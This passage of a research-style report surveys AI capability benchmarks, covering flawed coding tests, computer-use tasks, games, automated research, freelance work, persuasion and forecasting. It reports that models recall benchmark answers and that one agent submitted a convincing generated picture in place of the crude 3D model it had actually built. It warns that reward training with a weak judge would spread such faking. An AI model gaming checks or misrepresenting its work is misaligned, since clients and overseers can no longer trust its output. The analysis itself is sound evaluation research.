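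Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. Some of their successes were also suspect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in a similar case its reasoning mentioned a feature added in a later version of the software. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recall details of some of the original fixes.

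METR's maintainers checked 27 problems for wrongly rejected solutions and found one for only 1 problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed and looked for tests that could reject a correct solution.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault was that the tests let incomplete solutions pass. In the remaining broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, a correct solution could fail. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of these, either by guessing the hidden requirements or by remembering them. These faults can't explain the whole rise, but they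 mean that progress can't be measured as precisely as the scores suggest, even in a subject known for reliable checks.

### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what happens to the extra code. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted AI tools with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The effects of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together were:

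| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, therefore rose by 180% while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. At each stage, people have to review or combine what the previous stage produced, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If code X and human effort H had equal weight, the output of one stage would be

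$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

With H fixed at 1, raising X from 1 to 2.8 raises Y to only 1.24, and even unlimited code would raise it to just 1.26.

This is evidence about how software companies work at least as much as about what models can do. If people reviewed code as slowly as before, releases would lag behind commits even if the code were excellent. But code that needed less review would ease the bottleneck, so a narrowing gap between commits and releases would suggest that the code was getting better. Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure quality directly, but they found that total use of newly launched apps hadn't risen in any of four large marketplaces, even though more apps were appearing. The new apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet.

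### Using a computer

Computer use is a better test of Patel's argument about grindability, because results are often easy to check but practice is hard to repeat. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab, contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It uses purpose-built copies of 31 websites, including an email service and a bank, so that every attempt starts from the same point.

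In one task, an agent has to claim travel expenses. It reads the company's instructions, matches receipts in an email account to charges at the bank, and finds missing personal details in an earlier claim. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should include. The benchmark scores the final state of the computer on an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. A language model judges only 11.5% of the total score.

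The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent satisfies. Full completion means satisfying every checkpoint in a task, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. If each task had 27 checkpoints and an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each one, its partial score would be about 95%, but it would complete only 25% of tasks. In practice, an agent's failures tend to fall in the same tasks, so one figure can't be calculated from the other.

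| System | Partial score | Full completion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | Creators' own test, June |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Creators' own test, June |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | — | Offline subset of the August version |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Reported by Simular |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August version, with changed tasks and grading |

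Steel.dev collected the last three rows from the companies' own reports, and one of those companies, Simular, helped create the benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in early September that the official rankings hadn't changed since 25 June. Fable's full-completion rate is about twice that of Opus 4.8, but the two can't be compared directly because Anthropic changed the tasks and grading. Simular's system and Fable are only 5 points apart on partial score but more than 13 points apart on full completion, so Astra's 72.6% is a poor guide to how many tasks it can finish. OpenAI reports that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%.

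The June results are a strong sign that skill at long programming tasks didn't transfer fully to office work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the office tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. METR had estimated the time horizon of another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more on software tasks. The two evaluations differ in models and grading, but the gap between their results is very wide.

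Misreading the screen can't fully explain why agents fail at computer use. *OSWorld 2.0* found that GPT-5.5 finished few tasks even though it spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs instead of clicking through windows. Agents in general lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user and didn't check their results. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. Long programming tasks also require an agent to keep track of details and correct its errors, so practice on them might have been expected to fix these weaknesses. But a programming agent usually gets an error message when something is wrong, whereas an expenses website will accept a claim for the wrong amount.

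Scores improved quickly over the summer, for at least two possible reasons. Better general skills may have carried over to office work, as Amodei would expect, or developers may have built copies of many websites and trained models on them, as Patel predicted. The published scores are consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing between them would require knowing which programs and websites each model was trained on, then comparing its results on those with its results on unfamiliar ones.

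### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Developers can restart such games, run as many copies as they want, and tell for certain whether a player has won, so the games have nearly all the training advantages of mathematics. They are interesting for transfer because a player can't rely on having memorised a particular game.

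The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game, while the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by 24 July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The software company MindStudio cites a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

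The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages what it can see of its earlier moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is used to compare companies on equal terms. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The lower figure is the better measure of how much Astra improved on earlier models. The higher one shows that Astra can play nearly all of the games well when it has suitable help remembering what it has tried.

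The March result is good evidence that transfer was weak at the time. Frontier models were already excellent at mathematics and code, yet they failed almost completely at games that people can learn by playing. The harness may have caused some of that failure, since Astra's score changed a lot with the choice of harness. But it probably didn't cause most of it, because later models did far better with the standard harness.

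The rise between March and September is harder to interpret. Pachocki's claim that reinforcement learning helps models to learn within a session would predict it, since a player learns an unfamiliar game by exploring it, forming a theory of its rules and revising that theory. If Astra had never practised on anything similar, the result would be the most impressive case of transfer in this area. But once the format was public, any developer could have produced thousands of games in the same style and trained on them. Keeping the test games private stops a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar games. If Astra did practise on such games, the result would resemble the logic-grid puzzles in *OMEGA*, where training on easier examples greatly improved performance on harder ones.

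A list of the environments in Astra's training would largely settle this. Without one, outsiders could test the same version of the model on new games that differ in more than their rules, such as games played through text, with several players or with goals that change during play. These games should be ones that people learn as easily as the old ones. If Astra did too, it would be hard to attribute its skill to practice on ARC-style games. If its score fell back towards zero, it had most likely learned one family of games.

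## Research, persuasion and other work that needs judgement

No program can tell whether a research paper is worth publishing or whether a client would accept an architect's drawings. To measure progress on such work, researchers have to pay people to judge it, so the studies are small and expensive. When a model does well, researchers often can't tell whether its skill transferred from other training or its developer found a way to train it on the task directly.

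### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs.

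The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. But the researchers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents abandoned these hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tested a few signals from inside the model, and when they failed, it argued that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

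The agents' built-in AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its scores as rewards. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test whether one can, because both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

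Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who ran the study disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. To check whether the agent software was to blame, the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent found a better dataset, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 properly because Anthropic limits its abilities in AI research.

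### Research with a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used it to build automated researchers at Anthropic. These agents had to train small models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one in about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and shared the results on a leaderboard.

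Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. On benchmark b, the agents tried to close as much as possible of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score of 1:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. For example, a method that raises one benchmark from 60% to 80% and another from 50% to 54% closes 0.5 of the first gap and 0.08 of the second. Its score is √(0.5 × 0.08) = 0.2, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.29. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by working only on the easiest one. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

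The leading method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which somewhat supports Amodei's emphasis on variety.

For seven of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The comparison favoured the AI, because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

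An earlier Anthropic project had a similar result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. That project also measured success numerically, by the strong model's performance.

In both projects, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an idea, and those were the decisions they got wrong. They also had to produce one good paper, whereas the automated researchers could try well over a hundred methods and keep the best.

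Researchers could test how much the missing score mattered in the two NeurIPS papers by writing a benchmark for each question and giving it to the same agents. If the agents then found good answers, their main weakness would be deciding what to measure. If they still failed, they would lack something that a score can't supply.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

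The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Quick corrections and major rescues are counted the same way, so the figure doesn't show how much help the agents needed.

An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removed much of the work that is hardest to check. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The claim is therefore compatible with the two NeurIPS rejections, since a system can do useful intern-level work without being able to run a project.

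### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers were paid to do, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. It has 240 projects, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and half of them took the original freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Trained graders compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

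Three graders assess each project, and Scale Labs reports that they agree 94.4% of the time. Graders could agree this often by chance, because even the best agent failed almost every project at the benchmark's launch. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

When the benchmark launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 now succeeds on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Some of the increase may come from the newer agents' better set-up, which included a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their work.

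The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human graders with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files. After calibration on older models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, which was nearly three times and more than twice the human graders' rates, respectively. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model and look around it, and current agents are bad at using 3D software.

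The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but that doesn't show it is good enough for training with GRPO, which depends on how the judge ranks attempts by the same model. If some of those attempts fake the picture and the judge prefers them, training will make faking more common.

Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. This counts somewhat against Pachocki's argument that practice on long tasks should help with work that is hard to evaluate, because length wasn't what made these projects hard.

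Models do far better on GDPval, a test of office work that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built at OpenAI (*GDPval*, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. The tasks call for work such as reports, briefs, presentations and spreadsheets. *GDPval Benchmark Design* explains that experts from the same occupation then compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

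BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs* reports that GPT-4o's work matched or beat a professional's in 13.7% of comparisons. CoinGeek reports 38.8% for GPT-5 and 47% for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first results. The top model in updated results reached roughly 74%.

Models may do better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index because they handle documents and spreadsheets better than 3D models and video. Neither test covers a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't mean that AI could replace the professionals who do this work. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that require direct contact with clients or take a long time to evaluate.

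Neither set of scores can show whether the skill transferred, because developers may have trained the models on similar work. A developer can pay accountants or designers to grade a model's practice work, or turn their standards into rubrics. OpenAI has also published 220 GDPval tasks and an automated grader, so any developer could train a model on tasks very similar to the test.

### Persuasion

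AI is already better than experts at persuading people in written conversation, a task that needs judgement about what a particular person will find convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems or human persuaders tried to convince 6,923 people. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

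In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

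Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI for about eight hours and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, about 55 words per message instead of 294. This cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

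AI's advantage therefore came mainly from writing more and faster. The slowed-down version still matched coached champions, which is impressive for a skill with no set of correct answers. But across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very bad at noticing inaccurate ones. Skill at persuasion is thus poor evidence of skill at work where the claims have to be true.

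AI also did better when money was at stake. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The experiments used commercial models that were given instructions on how to persuade, and can't show where their persuasive skill came from. The models were trained on a vast number of arguments, and RLHF rewards responses that people like, which may include convincing ones. Some of the skill could also have transferred from other training.

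No program can check whether an argument is convincing, but a developer could measure this within minutes by asking people their views on the topic before and after a conversation.

A model rewarded for changing people's opinions, as measured straight after a conversation, would mostly learn to produce changes that don't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

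### Forecasting

Forecasts also depend on judgement, but events eventually show which ones were right. Developers can train a model without waiting for new events by using questions whose answers are already known. *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that the company LightningRod trained a model on 100,000 past questions. This works only if the model hasn't already read what happened, because otherwise it will learn to remember outcomes instead of forecasting them.

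The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems compete. In June 2025, the best AI system that Metaculus had built came 25th. In the next cup, a system from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549 contestants, and Mantic came fourth in the cup that ended in January 2026. Each cup has only about 50 or 60 questions, so luck affects the rankings.

According to a calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the best human forecasters are still slightly ahead of AI in theory, and AI should catch up in about six months. This relies on an estimate about nine months old, and the post also reports that a few top forecasters are no longer confident of beating the AI systems.

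This progress is weak evidence of transfer, since at least some developers trained directly on forecasting. It does show that models can be trained on tasks whose results take a long time to check, if enough old cases exist. The same method might work for other decisions with recorded outcomes, such as whether to approve a loan. It would work less well for a company's strategy, because nobody can go back and try a different one.

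### Slower progress or none

A model may be improving quickly at work it still does badly. Scale AI's talk *New Frontier of AI* contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions. It also cites the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index at the time, about 2.5%, which is now badly out of date.

The index is one of the few human-graded tests that cover several generations of models from the same developers:

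| Anthropic model | Success rate | OpenAI model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | | |

One project is worth about 0.4 points, so the smallest differences mean little. But both developers' models improved at every step, and the latest gains are too large to be chance alone. GDPval scores also rose, roughly linearly over time according to Patwardhan and colleagues. The claim that models don't improve without an automatic check is wrong for these two kinds of work.

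It is harder to say whether they improve more slowly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects, rose by 13 percentage points in about eight months, while the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro rose by 57 points in a different eight-month period. But the Remote Labor Index score grew by a larger factor, 6.3 compared with 3.4. METR's comparison of code reviewers with automatic tests was also inconclusive about the rate of improvement.

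The evidence on research judgement is much thinner. Anthropic tested how well Claude chose what to do next in a research session and found clear improvement over about five months, but another copy of Claude did the grading. Kirgis and colleagues have human grades for only one generation of models. In their pilot runs, Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning switched off produced papers too poor to send to the authors, so longer thinking helped somewhat. They plan to test newer models on more papers. To measure improvement, they will need the same reviewers to grade papers from old and new models without knowing which model wrote each one.
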